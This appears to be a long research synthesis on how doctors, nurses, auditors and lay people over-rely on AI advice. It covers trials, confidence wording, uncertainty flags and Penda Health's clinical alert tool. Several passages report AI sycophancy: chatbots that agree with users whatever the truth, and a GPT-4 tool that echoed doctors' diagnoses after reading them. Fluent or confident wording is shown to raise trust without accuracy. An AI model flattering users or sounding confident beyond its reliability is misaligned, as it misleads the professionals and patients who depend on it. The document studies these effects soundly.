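| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91% / 94% | No such cases / 30% |

Radiologists were much better at avoiding wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but no better than with the plain answer. Those who saw the reasoning also agreed with a right diagnosis about as often when the reasoning was faulty as when it was sound. If they had been checking the reasoning, at least some of them should have hesitated when it was faulty.

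Another possible cause of the gain is that GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues tested this in two ways. In a statistical model that adjusted for the AI's correctness, the step-by-step format still had an advantage. But it had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format. They point out that this second test discards the cases in which AI support made the most difference, but the benefit of the explanation itself remains unproven.

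The list of five most resembles normal medical practice, in which doctors compare several possible diagnoses, and it led to the most over-reliance. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. Radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, so a developer who chose between them by asking users would not have discovered the problem with the list.

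Two other studies found little benefit from explanations when the AI was wrong. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians were 61.7 percent accurate with systematically biased AI predictions and 63.9 percent accurate when the same predictions came with explanations, a difference that was not significant. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study of blood disorders, doctors answered, saw the model's answer, and then saw its reasoning. When the model's response was biased, their answers often failed to improve or got worse, and reading the reasoning didn't help. Yet they were more likely to rate a biased response as neutral or negative. As with the nurses Choudhury and colleagues studied, their ratings reflected the quality of the advice better than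 their decisions did.

### A second opinion in traffic-light colours

A warning about a particular answer seems to work better than an explanation of it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) followed up the earlier trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors saw the recommendations alone. The other half also saw two cues:

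- a statement of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, to set their expectations
- an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a traffic-light colour, based on the average of three language models from different families

Doctors with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). If planted errors lowered these doctors' scores by about as much as they lowered scores in the earlier trial, the cues offset roughly half of the drop. This comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

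The trial tested the traffic light and the general statement about accuracy together, so it can't show which of them worked. The traffic light is the more likely cause, because a general statement can't help doctors decide which advice to reject, whereas the light rates each case separately. It only helps if it turns red when the advice is wrong.

The second check may have worked unusually well in this trial because the researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice by hand, and the three other models were unlikely to share them. Without inserted errors, models do sometimes make the same mistake, for instance when a rare disease looks like a common one. All three would then approve the wrong answer, and the doctor would see a green light. As with the inspector and the crack-detection tool, the second check helps only if it fails on different cases from the first. A hospital could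 test this before buying such a system by counting how often the light is green on the AI's own past mistakes.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make professionals commit to an answer before the AI gives its own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* with 70 American doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group wrote down their own diagnoses and next steps, gave these to the AI, read its response and then revised or kept their answers. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its analysis with the doctor's and comment on the differences.

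| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' first answers, without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before the AI | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Doctors did better with the AI than without it, whether they saw its advice before or after giving their own answer, and the three-point difference between the two orders could be chance. On the parts that matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. Answering first therefore brought no benefit over seeing the AI first, and may have made doctors' answers worse.

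The trial doesn't settle whether answering first protects doctors against bad advice. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's responses, and the AI was better than the doctors, so staying closer to its answer tended to raise a doctor's score. Among doctors who answered first, the AI's response improved the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. A trial with more AI mistakes might have favoured answering first.

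The design also had an unexpected flaw. When the doctors answered first, the AI read their answers and tended to agree with them, so its second opinion could simply repeat theirs. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. Developers could avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it sees the doctor's.

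Patients may prefer doctors to answer before seeing an AI's advice, although this order did no better than the reverse. In Schaffernak and colleagues' experiments, people who imagined being patients trusted a doctor more if the doctor had formed an independent view before looking at an AI's diagnosis. A clinic that chose its procedure by patients' trust would have its doctors answer first, and Everett, Bunning and colleagues' figures suggest that its patients might get slightly worse decisions.

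The doctors liked both versions. At least 95 percent in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, and 96 to 97 percent said its recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. These ratings are too high to distinguish the cases the AI improved from those it made worse.

### When the AI scores higher than the doctor

Everett, Bunning and colleagues designed their system in response to a disappointing result from 2024. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues found that access to a language model made no significant difference to the diagnostic reasoning of 50 doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76 percent for doctors with the model and 74 percent for those without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than doctors without it. Everett,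 Bunning and colleagues' trial used the same cases and scoring, and its doctors scored much closer to the AI but still didn't beat it. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, no group of radiologists beat the AI either.

Reviews that combine many experiments find the same thing. Medical Economics reports that where AI alone did better than people, adding a person to double-check it made the results significantly worse. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone. One reason it gives is algorithm aversion, the tendency to overrule a program even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts, so they may avoid bad advice partly because they resist advice in general.

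Choudhury and colleagues' results show how this can happen. Their participants accepted 83.5 percent of right advice and 50 percent of wrong advice. If an AI is right in a share *q* of cases, and people keep to those rates, then

share of correct decisions = 0.835 × *q* + 0.50 × (1 − *q*).

In the experiment *q* was 48 percent, and the participants made the correct choice 66 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent if they had accepted everything. With an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, the same habits would give 80 percent, and accepting everything would give 90. The two approaches give the same result when the AI is right about 75 percent of the time. People would probably accept more advice from a better system, which would change these figures, but to do better than accepting everything they would have to be much more selective about what they reject. With the 90 percent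 system, a nurse who still caught half of its mistakes would do worse than accepting everything if she rejected more than about one in 18 of its correct recommendations.

That calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, so it undervalues checking when accepting wrong advice is the more harmful mistake. The experiments also favour the AI by supplying each case as a finished written summary. In practice, a doctor has to examine the patient, decide what to ask and notice what is missing from the record, and the AI's answer depends on how well the doctor has done this.

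## How fluent and confident output raises trust without raising reliability

A doctor who reads an AI's diagnosis usually can't tell how likely it is to be right, so she has to judge it by what is on the screen, such as the wording, the length and any sources. Only some of these features correlate with accuracy, and a developer can improve the others without making the system more accurate.

### Judging reliability from cues

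Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, explain this kind of judgement with a model that draws on research into how people assess one another. Someone who meets a talkative stranger in colourful clothes may conclude that the stranger is an extravert. The talk and the clothes are cues, visible signs of a quality that nobody can observe directly. People also judge an AI system's trustworthiness from cues, and on this account they judge it accurately only if:

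- the cue is relevant, meaning that it varies with the system's actual trustworthiness
- the cue is available to them
- they detect it
- they use it properly, giving it the right weight

Suppose a solicitor is deciding whether to rely on a legal research tool. The share of false citations in independent tests is a relevant cue, but it can't help her if the maker keeps it secret. If the maker publishes it behind a link that is easy to miss, she may not notice it. If she sees it, she may still give it less weight than the three good answers she got that morning. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that lay people's judgements depend more on a few experiences of their own than on large-scale tests.

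People also respond to irrelevant cues, such as human-like qualities, which a developer can add to any system, even a bad one. Fluent prose from a language model is a similar cue. Telling users to read more carefully won't help much if they are judging the output by its prose.

Judgements also spread from person to person. If the solicitor tells her colleagues that the tool is excellent, they may trust it on her word, even though she based her opinion on its style.

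### Why fluency was a better cue with human writers

A person needs some knowledge to write a clear, confident memo about a lease. Writers who don't understand break clauses tend to be vague about them or misuse the terms. Fluency was therefore a usable sign of a writer's knowledge, though an imperfect one because there have always been confident impostors.

Suppose that 70 percent of memos are sound, whoever writes them. Among human writers, 80 percent of the sound memos are fluent and 30 percent of the unsound ones. The chance that a fluent memo is sound is then

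(0.70 × 0.80) ÷ (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.56 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 86%.

A language model writes almost everything fluently. If 98 percent of both its sound and unsound memos are fluent, the same calculation gives a 70 percent chance that a fluent memo is sound, which is the reader's estimate before looking at the style. A reader who judges the model's fluency as they would a human writer's will still put the chance at 86 percent.

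Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, suggest two reasons why models explain wrong answers so convincingly. The first is that developers train models on people's choices between answers, and people tend to choose long, detailed ones. The second is that once a model has produced an answer, it may generate whatever text fits that answer best. They didn't test either reason. Ibrahim and colleagues add that models present invented facts in the same fluent language as true ones, which can lead users to mistake fluency for reliability.

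### The same answer in different words

If people judge answers partly by their wording, changing only the wording should change how often they rely on them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this for dozens of opening phrases in a simulated trivia task. Five of them show the range:

| Opening phrase | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
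| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People relied more on answers introduced with "I would answer it's" than with "I'm pretty sure it's", so an answer doesn't have to sound boastful for people to believe it. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the gap between 4 and 96 percent is far too large to be due to chance.

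Steyvers and colleagues used answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. For each answer, they calculated the probability the model assigned to it, which they call model confidence. Across their experiments, 301 people read the models' answers and explanations without seeing these probabilities, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

Model confidence and human confidence can be compared by how often each is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50 percent. Model confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the model, but the confidence of people who read the models' usual explanations was higher for it only 59 to 60 percent of the time. The models' confidence therefore contained information about accuracy that their explanations didn't give readers. People also overestimated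 how accurate the models were.

A further experiment kept the answers the same but varied the explanations, which the models wrote in three tones ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") and at three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, and the briefest versions gave only the answer and the level of confidence. People were more confident in an answer when the tone was more assured or the explanation was longer. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence favoured the right answer 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with none.

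Part of the effect of tone may have come from content, because the models wrote a new explanation for each version and the "not sure" versions sometimes gave real grounds for doubt. People's response to length is harder to defend as good judgement, because the extra 80 words gave them more to check and they did no better.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied both whether an AI's answers were right and how the AI presented them. The 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The AI gave a right or wrong answer to each question, with or without an explanation and with or without links to three sources.

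| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Rating of the justification, right answer (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
| Rating of the justification, wrong answer (1–7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Without sources, people rated the justifications for wrong and right answers almost equally, at 5.51 and 5.52. They were also slightly more confident in their final answers after seeing a wrong answer with an explanation (5.47 out of seven) than after seeing a right one with an explanation (5.26). *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found similar overconfidence, with people's confidence averaging above 0.6 out of one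 when their judgements were wrong.

Sources did better, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people got the question right 37 percent of the time if they opened a source and 24 percent if they didn't. So even after opening a source, they usually followed the wrong answer, although the sources were real and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant sources might make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it.

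People agreed with 69.7 percent of wrong explanations that contradicted themselves and 83.3 percent of those that were consistent. In one contradictory explanation, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so the difference may partly reflect those three questions. If contradictions do make people more skeptical, a developer who removes them without correcting the underlying mistakes will make those mistakes harder to spot.

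### Advice that people prefer to a professional's

Other experiments compared AI advice with advice from doctors and lawyers. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3, an older model, to answer 150 medical questions from a website where doctors reply to the public. Four physicians sorted its answers by accuracy. About 100 people then rated a selection of answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written each one.

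| Answer | Trustworthiness | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Readers' trust in the AI's answers was only 0.2 points lower for answers that physicians judged inaccurate. The accurate and inaccurate answers didn't differ significantly in length, tone or readability, so the comparison comes close to changing accuracy without changing the wording. But "low accuracy" included answers that physicians thought doubtful, and some readers may have been right to see little wrong with them.

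The doctors scored lowest for trust, and people also found their answers harder to understand. Some of the doctors had typed in a hurry and made spelling mistakes such as "circulaiton", which a readability formula based on word and sentence length doesn't detect. Readers may have taken these mistakes as a sign that the medical advice was careless too.

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in the UK with 288 lay people in total. In two of them, people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's. In the third, people could tell the two apart more often than chance, so the model's advice had a somewhat recognisable style.

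One question concerned a neighbour who seemed about to demolish a house without permission. The lawyer answered that demolition needs planning permission. The model described an offence that applies in conservation areas, although the question didn't mention a conservation area. The researchers didn't match the two kinds of advice for length or complexity, so the experiments can't show which feature people preferred. People's willingness to act on advice also doesn't show that the advice was good. A firm that tested a legal chatbot by asking the public which advice they would act on could choose advice that was better written but legally worse.

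### Agreement and flattery

Agreement is another cue that loses its value when a system produces it too readily. Suppose a surveyor is 70 percent sure that a crack in a wall is harmless. She consults a colleague who is right about such cracks 80 percent of the time and hasn't heard her opinion. If the colleague agrees, the chance that she is right rises to

(0.70 × 0.80) ÷ (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.56 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 90%.

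Suppose a professional has a 70 percent chance of being right. If she tells a chatbot what she thinks, and it agrees with users 95 percent of the time whether they are right or wrong, its agreement leaves that chance at 70 percent. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that it can lead people to regard an answer as accurate because it matches what they already believed. In a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, the AI gave the same diagnoses as doctors much more often after reading theirs.

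Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, cite earlier work in which people favoured AI responses that agreed with their views. Their own experiment suggests that people don't always want agreement with a conclusion. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three chatbots advised on each dilemma:

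| What the chatbot offered | How often people chose it to ask for advice |
|---|---|
| The decision that the person's values favoured, for reasons based on those values | 31% |
| The same decision, for reasons based on a competing value | 29% |
| The opposite decision, for reasons based on the person's values | 40% |

The preference for the opposite decision disappeared when people chose chatbots for new tasks. The share who wanted none of the three chatbots rose from 12 percent when the chatbot would only advise to 38 percent when it would act for them. People may therefore like an adviser that challenges them but not want it to act for them.

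The result is weak evidence against the appeal of flattery, because Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, and some participants may have agreed with the "opposite" decision. The experiment measured which chatbot people chose, and the dilemmas had no correct answers to compare with those choices.

The study does show that a system can appeal to people through its reasons as well as its conclusions. The researchers used each value to argue for both decisions, so an argument that appealed to someone's values was no evidence that its conclusion was right. A valuation tool could justify a wrong figure by citing the considerations a particular surveyor cares about most.

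### Separating the effect of accuracy from the effect of wording

To find out whether people trust a system for its accuracy or for its presentation, a researcher can vary each while holding the other fixed:

1. Keep the style and length the same, and vary how often the system is right.
2. Keep the answers the same, and vary the wording.
3. Measure how often people rely on the system in each case, and compare the two effects.

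Researchers can easily produce versions of an answer that differ in how confident they sound. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a prompt that asks a model to write 50 sentences that express the same answer, ranging from high confidence to complete uncertainty.

In a test of this kind, surveyors might each use one of four versions of a tool that summarises leases. The researcher would record how often they use a summary without opening the lease.

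| | Cautious wording | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of summaries right | 50% | 70% |
| 90% of summaries right | 55% | 75% |

The surveyors' reliance on the tool rises by 20 points when it sounds confident, but by only five points when it is much more accurate. Only the five-point increase reflects warranted trust. If the tool's maker were rewarded for reliance, it would gain more from changing the wording than from reducing the errors.

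The comparison depends on how large the two changes are, so a firm should test changes it could realistically make in its next update. As in Jacovi and colleagues' three-step test, the surveyors also need a fair chance of noticing the errors.

Kim and colleagues' experiment comes close to this design, although it varied whether individual answers were right, not how often the system was right overall. Averaged over the other conditions, an explanation raised agreement with Theta from 71.8 to 79.5 percent. People agreed with 74.7 percent of right answers and 76.5 percent of wrong ones. The questions exaggerate this failure to tell right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often looked more plausible than its right ones. Professionals working in their own field should do better, but these experiments didn't test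 them.

### A less trusted system can give better results

Suppose two systems each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. One always sounds certain. The other flags 40 of its answers as doubtful, and gets only 16 of those right but 54 of the remaining 60.

A user of the always-certain system can't tell which answers to doubt, so he accepts them all and gets 70 right. With the flagging system, he accepts the 60 unflagged answers, 54 of which are right, and answers the other 40 questions himself. If he gets 55 percent of those right, his total is 54 + 22 = 76. The flags have to be informative. If the system flagged 40 answers at random, about 28 would be right, and replacing them with his own would lower his total.

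| | Always certain | Informative flags | Random flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers he accepts | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Right among those | 70 | 54 | 42 |
| Right among those he answers himself | – | 22 | 22 |
| Total right | 70 | 76 | 64 |

He may well rate the flagging system lower, because it flags 40 answers as uncertain and leaves him to answer those questions himself. The always-certain system would also score higher on a count of accepted answers, by 100 to 60.

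His beliefs about the answers are more accurate with the informative flags. Suppose he takes a certain tone to mean a 95 percent chance of being right and a flag to mean 50 percent. Steyvers and colleagues measure the average gap between such beliefs and the truth with a figure called expected calibration error. For the always-certain system it is 95 − 70 = 25 points. For the flagging system it is

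0.6 × |95 − 90| + 0.4 × |50 − 40| = 7 points.

Flags this good are realistic. For a right answer and a wrong answer picked at random, they would rank the right one higher 79 percent of the time, counting ties as half. That is only slightly better than the model confidence that Steyvers and colleagues calculated for GPT-4o.

The benefit also depends on what the user knows. The system is right on 40 percent of its flagged answers, so someone who would get fewer than 40 percent of those questions right should accept the flagged answers too. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments were in this position. When they rejected a model's answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. When the researchers selected cases in which the explanation's tone matched the model's confidence, participants were better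 at judging which answers were likely to be right, but their own answers were no more accurate because they knew too little to replace the bad ones. A tax lawyer is better placed to replace a bad answer to a flagged tax question.

### When expressing doubt helps and when it harms

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) found the same split between trust and results in an experiment where 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a 2023 AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. For some participants, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", while for others the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's unclear, but it seems". The rest of the text was identical.

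| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to trust the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Questions answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |

Of the three groups that used the AI, people who saw first-person hedges trusted it least and gave the most correct answers. One of them complained that the AI was "very non-committal". A developer who chose between the versions by trust score would have picked the one with impersonal hedges or the one with no hedges. People without the AI got 74.2 percent of answers correct, about as many as the best group, and nearly all of them searched the internet for answers.

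The hedges helped even though the researchers had placed them at random, so a hedge was no sign that an answer was wrong. It simply made people more cautious, which paid off because the AI was wrong half the time. The same caution had a cost when the AI was right. Among people who saw impersonal hedges, accuracy on the AI's right answers was 94.8 percent without a hedge and 83.1 percent with one. On its wrong answers, it was 32.8 percent without a hedge and 48.0 percent with one. If the AI is right in a share *q* of cases and people respond in the same way,

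change in accuracy from adding a hedge = 15.2 × (1 − *q*) − 11.7 × *q* points.

A random hedge doesn't change people's accuracy when the AI is right about 57 percent of the time, but lowers it by about nine points when the AI is right 90 percent of the time. People might pay less attention to hedges from a system they knew was good, but a tool that attaches the same disclaimer to every answer could still cause under-reliance. Current models make fewer mistakes than the 2023 search engine, so their hedges need to be more selective.

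Design guidance in Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* presents first-person hedges as a way to reduce over-reliance, but warns that they can backfire and advises developers to test them with the system's actual users. *I'm Not Sure, But…* also warns that someone could add expressions of doubt to false claims to make them more persuasive. A few of its participants already suspected that the AI hedged to seem thoughtful or to avoid blame.

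A buyer can check whether a system's uncertainty flags are informative by comparing how often its flagged and unflagged answers are wrong. In the two-system example, 60 percent of the flagged answers and 10 percent of the unflagged answers are wrong. If the two rates were about the same, the flags would make the system sound more cautious without showing which answers were more likely to be wrong.

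## Records and cases from professional use

To check whether a tool's uncertainty flags are informative, someone has to know which of its answers were wrong. Experimenters know this in advance, but a firm using AI on live work often doesn't. The firm can easily log who opened the tool and how often staff rejected its output, but it can't tell from those records whether staff were right to follow the output.

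### Audit: counting users

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how the six largest UK audit firms (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve and monitor automated tools, which include ordinary data analytics as well as AI. All six firms tested tools before auditors used them, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected output.

Firms monitored the tools much less afterwards. They mostly counted how many audit teams used the more popular tools, typically for licensing purposes. None formally monitored the tools' effect on audit quality. One firm reported usage against targets, but a target can give a manager who is behind on it a reason to run the tool on an audit it doesn't suit.

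A firm could fairly reply that a tool's effect on audit quality is hard to measure. If an audit misses a fraud, the fraud may come to light years later or never. Simple comparisons can also mislead. Suppose inspectors find serious faults in 8 percent of audits that used a tool and 12 percent of those that didn't. The tool may have helped, or teams may have used it mainly for clients with tidy electronic records, whose audits would have had fewer serious faults anyway.

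Firms should still measure what they can despite this difficulty. A firm could introduce a new tool to half of its teams, chosen at random, and compare the two halves. It could also run the tool on old accounts in which investigators later found a fraud. The FRC encourages firms to develop measures of the tools' effect on quality, so that they can put resources into the most useful tools and identify those that aren't having the desired effect. It adds that firms may sometimes notice a tool's role when they investigate the causes of problems in an audit. These investigations won't reveal mistakes that nobody noticed, because they begin with a known problem.

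The firms described their practices in 2024, when their generative AI was limited to chatbots and similar aids, so they may monitor more now. The FRC's list of such reviews, *Audit Thematic Reviews*, included nothing newer on the subject in September 2026. The FRC's March 2026 guidance on generative AI describes how firms can gain confidence in a tool, but not what they do in practice.

### Finance: watching what happens to customers

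In October 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn from its supervision of firms, its contact with the industry and its testing schemes. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) creates no separate rules for AI. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), it helps firms apply existing rules on the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (the ability to keep services running when something fails).

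Financial News' *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) lists weak oversight and gaps in monitoring among the findings, but examples of poor practice can't show how common it is.

The Consumer Duty already requires firms that serve the public to check whether their customers are getting good outcomes in practice. These outcomes are better to monitor than AI use. The FCA reviewed how firms do this in July 2026, though the review wasn't specific to AI. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that smaller firms may use a focused set of indicators if they can show how they identify and address harm to customers.

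An insurer might use AI to recommend whether to pay or refuse each claim. If staff accepted 95 percent of the recommendations, this would count as success in a usage report. To monitor outcomes, the insurer would need to find out how many refused customers had valid claims and whether vulnerable customers were refused more often. Complaints would provide only part of this information, because some people with valid claims give up after the first letter. The insurer would also need to re-examine a random sample of refused claims, including those that drew no complaint.

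The FCA warned firms about over-reliance on AI providers, according to Insurance Post's *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers* (2026). Depending on a provider is a different problem from accepting wrong output, because an insurer whose staff check every recommendation could still be unable to handle claims if its only provider went offline for a week.

### A tool that checks clinicians in Nairobi

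Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has published much more detailed records than the audit firms have. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to read the officers' notes during a visit and look for mistakes.

In the first version, clinicians had to press a button to get feedback. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases and found no harmful advice, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run automatically. A green tick means the tool found no concerns, and a yellow bell means it has advice that the clinician may open. A red alert interrupts the visit until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician may leave the decision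 unchanged.

In early 2025 Penda gave the new version to half of its clinicians, chosen at random. For the other half the tool ran in "shadow mode", recording the alerts it would have given without showing them, so that Penda could compare the two groups' notes by the same standard. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes the results. Penda's partner in the study was OpenAI, which makes the underlying model and had an interest in a good result.

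Penda's main indicator was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last rating of at least one part of the notes was red. Managers coached clinicians who made little use of the advice and publicly recognised those who used the tool well. This approach was sensible if clinicians were ignoring good advice, as the earlier review suggested. But the AI's own ratings determine what counts as red, so the indicator measures agreement with the AI. A clinician who gave in to a mistaken red alert would lower the rate as much as one who corrected a real error.

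The share of visits with a red alert at the first assessment fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who had the tool. According to the study, this is a sign that they learned to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. They may also have learned what to write to avoid alerts. For example, missing vital signs triggered a red alert. Alerts would fall if clinicians began taking every patient's temperature, which improves care, but also if they only began writing down temperatures they had always taken.

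A smaller trial followed from April to July 2025, and its results came out in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. Its first two authors work at a medical research programme in Nairobi, not at Penda or OpenAI, although some of their co-authors work at Penda. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and followed their patients for 14 days. The two studies together show how much the verdict on a tool can depend on the measure:

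| Measure | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' opinions | 2025 | All who answered said that the tool improved their care, 75% "substantially" |
| Errors that physicians found in the records | 2025 | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI |
| Patients who said they weren't feeling better | 2025 | 3.8% with AI, 4.3% without; could be chance |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 2026 | Odds 1.71 times as high with AI |
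| Patients' satisfaction | 2026 | Median score of 4 in both groups |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2026 | 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without; no clear difference |

In the last row, the raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with AI, but after statistical adjustment the odds of failure were 23 percent lower. Patients in the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. If patients at the first clinic were sicker, the raw comparison would make the AI look worse than it was. Agweyu and colleagues therefore adjusted for the clinic and the clinical officer. They estimate that the tool prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused.

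The tool may have a modest benefit that the trial was too small to confirm, since few patients in either group got worse. It may also improve notes more than care. Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, but the trial found no difference in how well they prescribed antibiotics or how often they diagnosed high blood pressure. A hospital that judged the tool by its staff's opinions or the quality of their notes would therefore rate it higher than one that judged it by patient outcomes.

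### What experts found behind the red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts and what clinicians did about them. The experts rated 918 of the alerts as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

An override rate is the share of a system's recommendations that people reject, and here it was 23 percent. Most of these overrides were probably mistakes, although the rate alone could be read as healthy scepticism. Only 82 of the alerts fell short of "mostly safe and appropriate", so clinicians rejected at least 150 good ones even if they also rejected all 82.

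The experts judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. At most 232 of these were outright rejections, so in at least 484 the clinician had followed the advice fully or in part. A log that recorded only whether the clinician made some change after an alert would have counted these cases as successes.

The experts had to read an alert to judge it, so a persuasive alert may have influenced them as well as the clinicians. They also reviewed only cases in which the tool raised an alarm, so the review can't show how often the tool displayed a green tick beside a dangerous mistake.

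### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

Hospitals often have no expert panel, only a log that shows the override rate going up or down. Suppose that doctors at one hospital reject 25 percent of an AI system's recommendations, and a year later they reject 15 percent. The system may have improved, or the doctors may have stopped checking so carefully. Both explanations can produce exactly the same rate:

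| Per 1,000 recommendations | First year | Second year: better advice | Second year: less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 700 | 900 | 700 |
| Right ones that doctors reject | 70 | 90 | 35 |
| Wrong ones that doctors reject | 180 | 60 | 115 |
| Override rate | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| Wrong ones that doctors follow | 120 | 40 | 185 |

In the "better advice" column, doctors check as carefully as before, rejecting 10 percent of right recommendations and 60 percent of wrong ones. The system makes fewer mistakes, so harmful acceptances fall from 120 to 40. In the "less checking" column, the system is no more accurate than before, and harmful acceptances rise to 185. The override rate falls in both cases, so a manager who saw only that rate would report growing trust.

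A rising rate is just as hard to interpret, because doctors may have become more careful, the advice may have become worse, or the system may be raising so many trivial alarms that doctors dismiss them unread. Penda encountered the last problem in testing. Clinicians could begin to ignore red alerts when the threshold for them was too low, so Penda relaxed its requirements for a full medical history.

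### Planting errors and reviewing cases blind

A hospital can tell the two explanations apart by inserting recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the doctors reject. If it inserted 100 errors that resembled the system's real ones, doctors in the "better advice" column would catch about 60 and those in the "less checking" column about 38. Thirty errors would be too few, because catching 18 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 41 to 77 percent.

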